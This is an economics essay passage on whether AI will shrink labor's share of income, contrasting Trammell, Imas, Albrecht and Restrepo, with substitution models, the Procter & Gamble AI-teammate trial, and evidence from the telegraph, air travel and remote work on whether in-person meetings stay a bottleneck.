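Now L is the fraction of a person's time that goes to human service, and 1 − L is the fraction that goes to enjoying machine-made goods, whose quality is N. Someone who spends all their time on human service gets a satisfaction of 1, and someone who spends all of it on machine-made goods gets N(1 − e^−K). Once the second number passes 1, every hour with a human provider lowers satisfaction, so the best choice of L is zero. If N is 1, the second number never passes 1, however many goods there are. If N is 1.1, it reaches 1 when K is about 2.4, and if N is 10, when K is about 0.1.

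Price does not appear in the formula, so people would turn down human service even if it were free. Trammell gives the example of rich people who prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber. They would not switch if the Uber were free, just as few commuters would accept a free ride on a slow horse. He thinks appetite, physical stamina and space at home limit demand in the same way, since eating a human-cooked dinner means giving up another dinner that may taste better. He also cites a 2026 argument by Yanagimoto that birth rates are falling partly because raising children takes time that parents could increasingly use in better ways. A government can pay for a child's upbringing, but that doesn't stop the other uses of a parent's time from improving.

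The model's result is more extreme than it needs to be because it assumes the twentieth hour with a person is worth as much as the first. Most people would miss the first hour much more, so they would cut back on human company without giving it up. One of Trammell's readers also objected that a taxi is an easy case, since in some services the human is what the customer wants. Much human company also isn't for sale, so people could spend far more time with friends and family without adding to anyone's wages.

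Still, under this argument, the kinds of human presence that Imas groups together differ in how much of the consumer's time they take. A handmade print takes none of its owner's time once it is on the wall, while a dinner takes the time of everyone at the table, plus the journey. Trammell considers whether tiny human contributions, such as a single human stitch in a machine-made sweater, could get around the problem, but doubts they would satisfy anyone who wanted a human touch.

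The argument's implications for business meetings are less clear. If AI makes the rest of an executive's day more productive, an hour at lunch with a client costs the firm more, but if AI takes over the rest of the day's work, the lunch takes no time away from it.

### Pay can rise while the share falls

Trammell's forecast is about labor's share of income, and he expects wages to rise under the simplest assumptions. He notes that Italians earn a small part of the world's income but more than they would if they were alone on Earth, because they can trade with everyone else. People could likewise gain from trading with robots.

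How much they would gain is uncertain. In the model with a rising ceiling, raising K and N together from 10 to 100 cuts the labor share from 9% to 1%, while a unit of human service still buys the same number of machine-made goods, though a wider range of them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find something similar in a different model, with explosive growth and stagnant wages in the long run. Historical evidence is more encouraging. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labor share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve countries they studied. Their evidence comes from decades when displaced workers could move to tasks that machines couldn't do.

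Trammell thinks wages could also fall to zero because of the cost of time. Breeders still raise racehorses, but there are far fewer horses than there used to be, because most became worth less than their upkeep. Similarly, a few exceptional musicians might earn fortunes while most people find no buyers for their time. He therefore doesn't think it matters much whether the labor share reaches exactly zero. A share below 5%, or one held up by a handful of stars, would raise much the same worries about inequality and about who has influence over the future.

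### Albrecht's objections

In *You are not a horse* (2026), Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law and Economics, responds directly to Trammell. For a complete collapse, he argues, no dollar that anyone spends could reach a human worker at any point in the supply chain. New machine-made goods would have to draw spending away from elder care, surgery, therapy, live performance and the skilled trades all at once. He adds that horses basically had one job, whereas displaced workers have always had other work to move to.

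He then offers a lower bound. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes to things in which at least 30% of the cost is human labor. The labor share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicts a share of exactly zero, but the bound holds only if the 15% does, and Trammell's argument about new products implies that the 15% would shrink. A share of 4.5% is also within the range Trammell regards as little different from zero. Albrecht responds that pay could still rise if the economy grew enough, but if workers get 60% of income today, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold before 4.5% of it matched their present total.

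Albrecht also cites historical evidence. In the American industries that buy the most software, workers receive 67% of value added, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. The long shift of spending toward services has also favored industries with a higher labor share. These facts show that partial automation need not hurt workers, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do everything, as Trammell assumes.

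Albrecht (2026) wrote *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* in reply to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel that assumes full automation. He argues that unless machines replace people perfectly in every task, labor's share of income reaches zero only if capital accumulates without limit. That requires the return on one more machine to always exceed the value it loses as it becomes obsolete plus the return savers demand for waiting. Fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return must stay above 33% no matter how many machines there are. Otherwise accumulation stops, and capital's share of income might settle at 60% or 70%.

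The objection has less force against the later essay, where Trammell drops the assumption that building a new machine always requires giving up the same amount of consumption. If one robot could build a hundred others in a year, the owner's return would easily exceed a 33% hurdle rate measured in robots, but it might not in dollars, because the price of robots would be collapsing.

Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would eventually lower wages, because savers would fund fewer machines until their returns recovered. If so, governments that wanted to redistribute the gains from AI, as Ozimek hopes they will, might do better to tax consumption or land.

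### How much counts as human service

The strongest reply from the relational side is that Trammell's examples are mostly singers, athletes and musicians, whereas Imas has ordinary service jobs in mind. Imas counts nearly 50 million people in the United States who already work in education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services.

Imas also rejects comparisons with the distant past, because medieval lords could not choose between a hand-sewn shirt and a cheap factory one. Today's rich have that choice, and many still pay for tailors and private chefs. Imas sees the long decline of artisans as a stage that ended once factory goods became cheap. Households bought machine-made chairs because they couldn't afford handmade ones, but their descendants may be able to afford them.

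Trammell answered that the rich of every period spend more on human service than the poor of the same period, but that little can be inferred from this about later periods. Today's middle class is richer than the medieval rich in most respects, and arguably spends less on human service, because it can buy things that did not exist then. Future households could likewise be richer than today's billionaires and spend less on human service. He conceded that if medicine and coffee count as partly human goods, their share may have risen over the centuries and could keep rising.

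The figure of 50 million isn't conclusive, because it includes much work that machines can't do yet. But Trammell's argument about time is weakest for these occupations. A concert competes with everything else a person might do that evening, whereas a patient on a ward will be there all day whoever does the nursing. Even spectacular new entertainment would not make a human nurse a worse use of the patient's time, though a robot could still be the better nurse.

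## The view that production will be reorganised to need little human contact

Imas and Trammell disagree about what customers will want to buy, but most business meetings aren't something a customer buys. A parts maker sends engineers to a car factory because the two firms have to agree on a design, and both would skip the trip if they could agree without it. A third view is that firms will reorganize their work to need few meetings, without waiting for machines that are good at them.

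Telephone companies once reorganised their service to need less human contact. A caller used to speak to an operator, who connected the lines by hand. The companies installed automatic switches and let callers dial the number themselves, rather than building a machine that could talk to callers. In conversation with Patel, Imas pointed out that this change took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, even though the technology already existed, and that most operators ended up in work that paid less.

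### The price of a scarce hour

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If meetings become 1% more expensive relative to machine work, firms cut meetings relative to machine work by about 2% when σ is 2 and about 0.5% when σ is 0.5.

Suppose a firm combines human contact, H, with machine work, M, and pays for each according to what a little more of it would add to output. In the formula economists most often use for this, the people receive the following share of the income:

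human share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − β)/β) × (M/H)^((σ − 1)/σ))

Here β is the share of income people receive when H and M are equal. Suppose β is 0.1, so people start with 10%, and AI then makes M a hundred times as large while H stays fixed.

| σ | Output | Human share | Pay for an hour of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 times as much | 92% | 84 times as much |
| 1 | 63 times as much | 10% | 63 times as much |
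| 2 | 83 times as much | 1% | 9 times as much |

When σ is 0.5, contact is a bottleneck. As the firm adds machine work, output can rise at most tenfold, and nearly all the income ends up going to the people who supply the contact. When σ is 2, the firm uses machine work in place of contact, and their share of income falls almost to zero. The 50-week project, which could go at most five times as fast, corresponds to a σ of zero.

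For meetings, σ depends on whether more of the other work can replace them. Suppose a company wants to sell scheduling software to a hospital whose director won't sign before meeting someone from the company. Another hundred pages of analysis won't help, so σ is close to zero. If the director would accept a six-month free trial and a money-back guarantee instead, cheap machine work can win the contract without a meeting, and σ is high. The company can't make this change alone, because the director has to accept the substitute.

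σ also depends on how long firms have to adapt. According to the *‘tech economics’ directory*, a page on the essay site Gwern, companies are so used to treating people as their basic building block that they have to rethink their processes before they can exploit automation. Until they do, they get absurdities such as software that clicks through screens designed for human clerks. A new company can simply start without the weekly meeting that an old one would have to abolish.

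The table also shows why firms would reorganise to need less contact. In the top row, doubling machine work again would raise output by only 4%, while finding a way to manage with half as much contact would raise it by 85%. The more tightly contact limits a firm, the more the firm gains by reducing its need for it. Pay rises in every row only because people are the sole suppliers of H and the firm still needs it, and managers and inventors would be trying to change both conditions.

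### When the person is the weak step

Kremer's O-ring theory, which gives Deming some hope for good managers, is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and the product's quality is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for each of the others and does them better.

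For example, suppose a consultant has ten hours for ten tasks and does each to a quality of 0.9 out of 1. The quality of the whole job is the product of the ten scores, 0.35. A machine then takes over five of the tasks and does each to a quality of 0.88. The consultant now has two hours for each of the other five and raises them to 0.95. The quality of the whole job rises to 0.41, even though the machine does its tasks slightly worse than the consultant did.

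Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when automation is partial, which is encouraging for anyone whose remaining tasks are mostly meetings. But they find that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so a firm may automate nothing for a while and then several tasks at once. A consultant could therefore have increasing time for clients for some years and then lose the client work to automation as well.

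Patel and Trammell think the theory will eventually work against people. In Deming's example, a person raises the success rate of the last of ten steps from 80% to 90%. Suppose instead that AI gets the last step right 99% of the time, and that the other nine steps each succeed 99.9% of the time. The firm then completes a $1 million contract 98% of the time with AI on the last step and 89% of the time with the person, so choosing the person costs it about $89,000 per contract on average. Near-perfect work on the other steps makes it more valuable to do the last step well, which favours the person only if they do it better than the alternative.

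Speed creates the same problem. Patel expects firms to build whole production processes around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form that people can't read. Even where a person has the comparative advantage at some step, the firm may lose more by fitting that person into the process than it gains. If two firms' systems can negotiate a supply contract in three minutes, requiring two managers to confirm it over lunch extends the process to a week.

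Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a more precise reason why comparative advantage can fail. Firms can let AI carry out a chain of consecutive steps without anyone checking in between. Suppose a person can do the middle step of five for $5 and AI can do it for $8. If the person also needs $4 worth of time to read the AI's work so far and pass the result back, the firm saves money by letting the AI do all five steps. A person might therefore keep a job at the start or end of a process but lose an equally suitable one in the middle.

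None of this applies when a person has to do the step. If a client will sign only after talking to a partner in the firm, a machine can't do that step. Law can have the same effect. Imas told Patel that licensing rules, and the need for someone to take responsibility for the work, will keep people such as lawyers involved whatever machines can do. Trammell thinks these rules are transitional, because people have changed what they entrust to one another many times and because he expects more efficient AI-run systems to outcompete the alternatives. He gave no date, and a rule that lasts thirty years would cover most of a lawyer's career.

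### Work that nobody needs to automate

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models a future in which wages are tied to the cost of computing and much human contact survives without limiting economic growth. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must keep expanding as the economy grows, or its price will rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work includes producing energy, advancing science and making decisions, while supplementary work includes hospitality, customer support, the arts and academic economics.

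In the model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If every project needed a decision that only people made, the number of projects would outgrow the supply of decisions, and the price of a decision would rise until it was profitable to use computing power instead. This can happen even if, as Smith argues, people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Ricardo's theory doesn't require the larger partner in a trade to specialize, and an AI sector that kept growing would end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, with people working alongside it or doing something else.

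Applied to meetings, this suggests that the contact most at risk is contact that delays other work. An approval meeting that delays a hundred projects is a good target for automation, while a hotel receptionist's welcome might survive for decades because it delays nothing. Restrepo expects people to keep many jobs in hospitality and live entertainment for this reason. Machines could do these jobs, but the computing power required would be worth more elsewhere.

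Those jobs would not make people rich. The limit on pay in Deming's example applies to them too, since a hotel would switch to machines if receptionists cost more than the computing power needed to replace them. This limit doesn't rise as the economy grows, because in the long run people and computers add to output separately, without raising each other's contribution. If computers contribute 1,000 units and people contribute 100, people receive 9% of the income. If computers contribute 100,000, people still contribute 100 but receive 0.1%.

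Restrepo estimates that all existing computers together can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and that the long-run limit is perhaps 10^54. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains together perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. By this measure people still have far more computing power than computers do, and the collapse in their share is some way off. But a machine may need much less computing power to do a person's job than the person's brain uses, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, and in that case the collapse would come sooner.

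Restrepo does find a lower limit on workers' total wages. Some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Under competition, they would stay in the AI economy only if they added at least as much there, so total wages can't fall below their old level. He admits that this argument fails if the zone must compete with the AI economy for land or energy, though he expects AI to increase the supply of such resources.

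The most important step in Restrepo's argument is his claim that, although people may prefer a human therapist, enough computing power could make up for any lack of human touch. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked that touch. Few parents would, but in that example the outcome matters far more than the company. It is harder to imagine any amount of computing power making up for the absence of friends at a wedding or the singer at a concert. If no amount would be enough for some services, the limit on pay would not apply to the people who provide them, and their earnings would depend on the question on which Imas and Trammell disagree.

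People may earn a great deal while machines still can't do their work. Restrepo expects large temporary wage premiums if AI improves in sudden leaps, followed by a drop when a worker's last protected task is automated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares this with the building trades, where construction workers on data centers earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other sites. That premium is for physical skill, but a premium for skill with clients could rise and fall in the same way.

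### Why bottlenecks might persist

Some economists think production will take much longer to do without people than the progress of AI suggests. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat every task as a bottleneck, or "weak link". They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, even lower than in the top row of the table above.

They have two reasons for choosing a low σ. First, most published estimates of σ between capital and labor are below 1, and several fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Second, the share of American private business income that pays for the use of computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew. If AI follows the same pattern, the work it does will become so cheap that most income will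 go to whatever it can't do, which might include meeting people.

However, Jones and Tonetti's own results give some support to the view that production will be reorganised. They point out that σ between capital and labor is higher when firms can move tasks from people to machines than when the division of tasks is fixed. They also estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Growth came mainly from handing new tasks to machines, so firms have been working around slow human steps for at least seventy years. The estimate is rough because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms automated and when, a method that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

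The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise argues that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth speeds up much. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) bases the forecast in its title on Jones's work. For someone choosing a career now, a bottleneck that lasts until 2060 would matter almost as much as a permanent one.

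Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, goes further and doubts that automation will ever cover everything. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), he compares the economy to a family that can't leave for Thanksgiving dinner until its slowest member is ready. As evidence, he notes that his computer can run a regression, the basic statistical tool of economics, on a million data points in a minute, while doing one by hand on a large dataset would take him a lifetime. Yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much, because other parts of their work hold them back. He thinks people who do such bottleneck tasks well will earn a good living.

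The Thanksgiving example also illustrates the opposing view, since a parent in a hurry would carry the shoes to the car and put them on during the drive. Jones's historical evidence shows that new bottlenecks have appeared after each wave of automation and that people have filled them. It can't show that people will fill the next ones if AI can learn new tasks as fast as people can. Jones says that nothing in history suggests machines could replace all labor, but that if they did, output would be enormous and the remaining problem would be who gets it.

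He worries more about mediocre AI. A company might replace its call center with a system that is worse than the staff but slightly cheaper. The staff lose their jobs, customers get bad service, and the savings are too small to make anything much cheaper. A very good system would at least lower prices and leave people with money to spend on other things. Firms could cut human contact for similarly small savings. If removing an account manager saves $60,000 a year and loses $55,000 of business, the firm will do it, even though customers are worse off and the economy gains very little.

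### Fewer people, fewer meetings

Firms can also reduce meetings without automating them, by putting fewer people on each job. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested part of this idea at Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, the company's professionals spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, as the company normally does. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing how each had been produced. The published version covers 791 people, while the first version counted the 776 who supplied complete data.

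| Who did the work | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 6% |
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 10% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 8% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations means a score about 10% higher. AI also provided some of the benefit of pairing researchers with commercial staff. Without AI, researchers working alone proposed technical ideas and commercial staff working alone proposed marketing ones, but with it, this difference disappeared. People with AI reported more excitement and less anxiety than people working alone without it, so AI also supplied some of the encouragement a colleague gives.

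The second person still helped. Pairs with AI produced about two and a half times as many top proposals as individuals without it, and they were the only group with a statistically reliable gain on this measure. Pairs without AI were also better at judging their own work, picking the best of their five initial ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI. A company that wants one outstanding product instead of many decent ones might keep people working in pairs.

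The experiment was also narrower than the argument that firms will need less contact. A current model might do better than GPT-4, but the pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for one day over Microsoft Teams. The results show that AI can replace a remote colleague in coming up with ideas, but not how a pair at the same table would have done. The participants also didn't have to persuade a factory manager to make the product.

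If the result carries over to larger teams, internal meetings could fall faster than headcount. Halving a team from eight people to four cuts the number of pairs who may need to talk from 28 to 6. The firm would have to run nearly five times as many projects, each with a team of four, to have as many pairs again.

Meetings with outsiders don't shrink in this way. Four people launching a shampoo have to win over the same supermarket buyer as eight did, and if the firm uses its spare staff to launch twice as many shampoos, it will have twice as much to discuss with the buyer. AI may therefore reduce meetings among colleagues well before it reduces meetings between firms, because the other firm has to agree to do without them.

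## Whether earlier communication technologies are a guide to AI

Since the 1860s, merchants and managers have been able to settle business at a distance, first by telegraph and later by telephone, email and video call. Enthusiasts repeatedly predicted that people would travel less as a result. People who expect in-person contact to remain a bottleneck often base their argument on the failure of those predictions. Economists have studied parts of this history closely, beginning with the Atlantic cotton trade.

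### Cotton by cable

Before July 1866, news crossed the Atlantic by steamship. A merchant buying cotton in New York had to guess what mills would pay in Liverpool when the cargo arrived, using Liverpool prices that were about ten days old. A telegraph cable cut that delay to about one day. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used the cable to measure what faster news was worth. The cable's timing helps the measurement because nobody could have planned around it. Engineers had failed four times over almost ten years, and the weather determined when the ship laying the fifth cable would finish.

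Steinwender collected daily cotton prices and shipments from newspapers for the year before and the year after the transatlantic telegraph cable opened. Liverpool and New York graded cotton the same way, so the prices were for the same quality. The gap between the two ports' prices fell by 35%, and average daily exports rose from 460 bales to 632. Prices also moved closer together before the cable opened when fast steamships brought fresher news, and further apart when the cable broke down. Something else, such as the end of the Civil War, is therefore unlikely to explain the change. Steinwender puts the gain at 8% of the value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of it came from better timing, since merchants could send more cotton when Liverpool was short of it.

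These merchants needed only a number by telegraph because they traded cotton of a known grade at a central exchange in each port. In *Spinning the Web*, Réka Juhász and Steinwender studied a harder case, the nineteenth-century trade in cotton textiles, and found that a telegraph connection raised trade in half-finished goods, such as yarn, more than trade in finished cloth. A buyer could specify yarn in a telegram but had to inspect a sample of finished cloth. The seller could post the sample, so even a product that was hard to describe did not always require a meeting.

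People can also convey much more than prices and specifications in writing if they make the effort. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2024) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that Japan was the only non-Western country to industrialize in the late nineteenth century because its government had put vast amounts of technical knowledge into writing.

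### What faster flights did

To measure the effect of meeting in person, researchers look for times when travel became easier for reasons unrelated to business, because they can't randomly choose which firms get to meet. One such change began in 1985, when the Soviet Union started letting foreign airlines fly nonstop across its territory, partly because it needed the foreign currency they paid in fees. It had previously barred almost all of them from doing so, and most flights between Western Europe and East Asia went by way of Alaska or the Middle East. A flight from London to Tokyo typically took 18 hours before the change and less than 12 after it.

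Söderlund (2020), in *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*, compared trade between Western Europe and East Asia with trade between other pairs of countries. The two groups followed similar trends until 1985, but trade between the two regions jumped in 1986 and 1987. Flight times between these countries fell by 19% on average, and their trade grew 28.7% more than that of the other pairs. Shorter routes also make air freight cheaper, so Söderlund repeated the analysis with goods that rarely travel by air, and the result hardly changed. A 10% cut in flight time raised trade in high-technology goods by about 7%. The estimate for low-technology goods was under 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

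This is probably the best evidence that business trips cause trade. Söderlund's method accounts for anything that changed a country's trade with everyone, such as a stronger yen, but not for something other than flights that increased trade only between these two regions. In the working paper, he estimated that the cost of business travel explains 85.3% of the tendency of countries to trade less the farther apart they are, but in the journal version, Söderlund (2023) claims only "a large share". He also counts every business trip as face-to-face interaction, even if an engineer inspects a factory's equipment and meets nobody. Some of the extra trade may therefore have come from skilled inspection or manual work on site, for which a robot or a good camera might one day replace the trip.

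Another natural experiment comes from pilot fatigue rules, which require extra crew and a place for them to sleep on flights of more than 12 hours, or about 6,000 miles. This makes longer flights much more expensive to run. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2016), in *Long-Range Growth*, applied this cutoff to 819 cities and found that companies own substantially more foreign businesses in cities just inside the limit than in cities just outside it. For example, Shanghai is 5,650 miles from Milan and 6,350 from Madrid. Airlines have flown nonstop between Shanghai and Milan since 2003, but there was no nonstop flight to Madrid before 2016. Shanghai has more than three times as many ownership links with Milan as with Madrid. Investment seems to have followed air travelers, even though money can move without them.

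Places near well-connected airports also grew faster, judging by how much brighter they became in satellite images taken at night. Tourists take the same flights, so the lights are weaker evidence about business meetings than the ownership links are. The gains were uneven. About three quarters of the additional ownership links were companies in rich countries owning businesses in middle-income ones. Vientiane, the capital of Laos, has many potential partners just inside the limit, but it was too poor to attract airlines.

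Faster travel also helps within a single company. *Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2011) found that when a new air route shortened the trip from an American company's headquarters to one of its factories, investment in the factory rose by 8 to 9%.

Telephones already existed when people made these trips, so faster planes would have added little if a call had been almost as good as a visit. *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Pauly and Stipanicic, 2021) comes closest to testing this. Between 1951 and 1966, jets cut travel times between American cities more than 2,000 kilometers apart by 41% on average. Pauly and Stipanicic estimate that this explains about a third (30% in a later version) of the increase in how often inventors at those distances cited one another's patents. The result holds after accounting for the spread of telephone connections.

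The effect may have weakened since. Bai, Jin and Zhou (2023), in *Proximity and Knowledge Spillovers*, studied airline routes introduced more recently and found that a 20% cut in travel time raised the flow of knowledge between cities by 0.5%. The average effect in the jet study, scaled to the same cut, would be about 1.6%. Phones and email may have taken over some of what trips used to do. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure citations between different units.

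### Why cheaper messages can lead to more meetings

Cheaper travel predictably leads people to meet more. AI makes messages easier to produce, and the effect on meetings is less obvious. *Information Technology and the Future of Cities* (Gaspar and Glaeser, 1996) models this problem for telecommunications. In the model, people choose how many contacts to have and whether to deal with them in person or electronically. When telecommunications improve, people move some of their existing relationships from meetings to calls, but they also take on more contacts, and many of the new ones lead to meetings.

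Suppose a cloth salesman visits each of his 10 customers four times a year, for a total of 40 meetings. He then gets a telephone, and calls replace half of the visits to each customer. If the time he saves lets him serve 30 customers, he has 60 meetings a year. With 20 customers he would still have 40, and with 15 he would have only 30. In general, if calls replace a fraction f of the meetings in each relationship, the number of relationships has to grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − f) for total meetings to increase. If calls replaced nine visits in ten, he would need more than ten times as many customers.

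The theory therefore allows either result. In *Information Technology and the Future of Cities: An Alternative Analysis*, Panayides and Kern (2005) use a more general model and also find that better telecommunications can raise or lower the demand for meetings, depending on whether people treat the two as complements or substitutes.

Gaspar and Glaeser's own data suggested that telecommunications complement meeting in person, or at least do not strongly substitute for it. Other evidence about the telephone is consistent with this. According to a Manhattan Institute article, some experts first expected the telephone mainly to relieve rural isolation, but by 1906 one of them called it "the greatest urbanizer on record". As late as the 1970s, more than three quarters of calls connected people less than six miles apart, who could easily have met. The Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications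 Technology* reports that in the 1990s email was most common in the largest cities, even after allowing for education.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the Atlantic cable or Soviet airspace, because it shows that people who call a lot also meet a lot, but not that the calls caused the meetings. People call their neighbors because those are the people they know, and big cities may have more early adopters of new technology.

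Cheaper communication also changed who got to meet in person. Glaeser and Ponzetto describe in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?* how better information technology made it easy for corporate leaders to manage production in cheaper places, often while staying in the older cities themselves. Of the twenty American cities with more than 450,000 people in 1950, all but three had lost population by 1980, mainly because manufacturing declined. Leamer and Storper argue that each round of improvement let routine activities spread out, but also made production more complex and more dependent on timing, which gave the people who coordinated it more reason to be near one another. They expected the internet to do the same. On this account, in-person contact kept its value, but factory workers in cities like Detroit did not benefit from the contact among executives in New York.

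A column in Slate compared the persistence of travel with the failure of the paperless office. Computers made documents so easy to produce that people printed more of them, and email likewise created more relationships and so more trips. But American use of printing and writing paper peaked around 2000 and has since fallen steeply, as screens improved and people got used to reading on them. Computers increased the demand for paper for decades before they reduced it, so the comparison now gives less reason to expect travel to persist.

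### The video-call years

Video calls are a closer substitute for meeting in person than any earlier tool, and the pandemic made a large share of the world's office workers try them at once. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid days in 2019, more than 60% in the spring of 2020 and about 28% in 2023. Most of the increase disappeared when offices reopened, but the 2023 share was still four times the 2019 share.

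Firms may have accepted this because it did them little harm. In 2024, Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang published *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, a randomized trial of 1,612 staff in jobs such as engineering, marketing and finance at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company that Liang chairs. For six months, staff born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in all week. Those who could work from home were a third less likely to quit. The researchers found no difference between the groups in performance reviews over the next two years, or in promotions. Before the trial, managers expected working from home to lower productivity by 2.6% on average. Afterwards, they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

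Everyone in the trial still spent at least three days a week in the office with colleagues they already knew. The result suggests that a fourth and fifth day in the office added little that the company could measure, but the first day might add a great deal. It also fits the idea that firms hold more meetings than they need. If so, they could ease the bottleneck by holding fewer, even without better technology.

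Business travel has recovered more fully than office attendance, at least in dollars. But spending in 2026 is forecast to be only about a fifth above its pre-pandemic level, while the world economy has grown by more than a third in dollars since 2019. Business travel used to grow faster than the economy and has now shrunk relative to it. This may be the first sign that a communication technology is replacing more business trips than it generates, though higher fares and climate targets may also have contributed.

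Trade provides another test. In a 2020 article, *The impact of travel restrictions on trade during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Söderlund calculated that a 50% increase in business travel time between all countries would cut world trade by about 20%. The travel bans were much more severe than that, yet the volume of trade in goods fell by only about 5% in 2020 and more than recovered in 2021, when many borders were still closed to business visitors. Söderlund had warned that his figure described a permanent change and that firms might maintain existing relationships through a temporary one, which probably explains much of the difference. An importer who had visited a supplier for ten years could manage two years on video, while one looking for a new supplier might have put off the search.

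### When the tool can replace one of the people

The telegraph, telephone, email and video call all carried messages between people, so every new relationship they made possible involved two people, either of whom might eventually want to meet. An AI agent can replace one or both of them. Cash machines and online shops had already replaced bank tellers and sales assistants, but mostly in routine transactions.

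Suppose AI allows the salesman's firm to triple its customers again, from 30 to 90, and two visits a year remain normal when there is a person on each side. If people still handled every relationship, there would be 180 meetings a year, and the firm would need more salespeople. Now suppose the firm uses software to deal with half of its customers, and half of the customers use software to do their buying. If these choices are independent, a quarter of the relationships have a person on each side.

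| Situation | Relationships | With a person at both ends | Meetings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits only | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Telephone | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| AI helps, but people handle every relationship | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Software replaces the person in half of relationships on each side | 90 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Software replaces the person in three quarters on each side | 90 | 5.6 | 11 |

Meetings fall quickly in the last two rows because the shares on the two sides are multiplied together. If people handle half the relationships on each side, the firm would need 120 customers to have as many meetings as it had with the telephone, and 480 if they handle a quarter.

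The overlap might not be random, however. Both sides may hand the same small orders to software and keep people on the large ones. If both sides automate the same half of the relationships, 45 still have a person on each side, and there are 90 meetings, more than in the telephone era. Most visits may also have always been for the large accounts. Even extensive automation could then leave the number of meetings nearly unchanged, provided it began with relationships in which nobody would have travelled anyway.

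Some office workers already describe something like the third row. *That meeting you hate may keep AI from stealing your job* (Miami Herald, 2026; first published in *The New York Times*) describes Dan Sirk, the chief marketing officer of two companies. With AI, he can build a website alone in about a month, where a team used to need three to six months or longer, and he plans to take on a third company. He already has about ten meetings a week. The third company would add about 50% more, and with a fourth, meetings would fill almost his whole working week.

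Sirk will have more meetings, but the total number across the economy may not rise. If each company's marketing chief attends five meetings a week, three companies need fifteen, whether one person attends them all or three people split them. If each company would otherwise have hired its own marketing chief, AI has removed two jobs without adding a meeting. If the companies could not have afforded one, AI has added both work and meetings.

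PolicyFly, which sells software to insurers and appears in the same article, is a clearer example of growth. AI let the firm set up its software for new customers faster, so it charged them much less up front, and demand appears to have risen. It grew from 20 employees to 28 in six months, and only two of the new hires are software engineers. Its chief executive, Cory Crosland, doesn't expect to automate much further for now, because customers want a human to reassure them. One small, growing firm can't show what will happen to its industry, and the new staff may do much of this reassuring by phone or video.

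Deming's job data suggest that the pattern is older and wider, since jobs with a lot of social interaction became more common in the same decades that computers took over technical tasks. According to the Miami Herald, Deming found that the people who did best combined social skills with substantive knowledge. An aging country would have needed more nurses even without computers, but the trend is at least consistent with the idea that machines that handle information complement people who deal with people.

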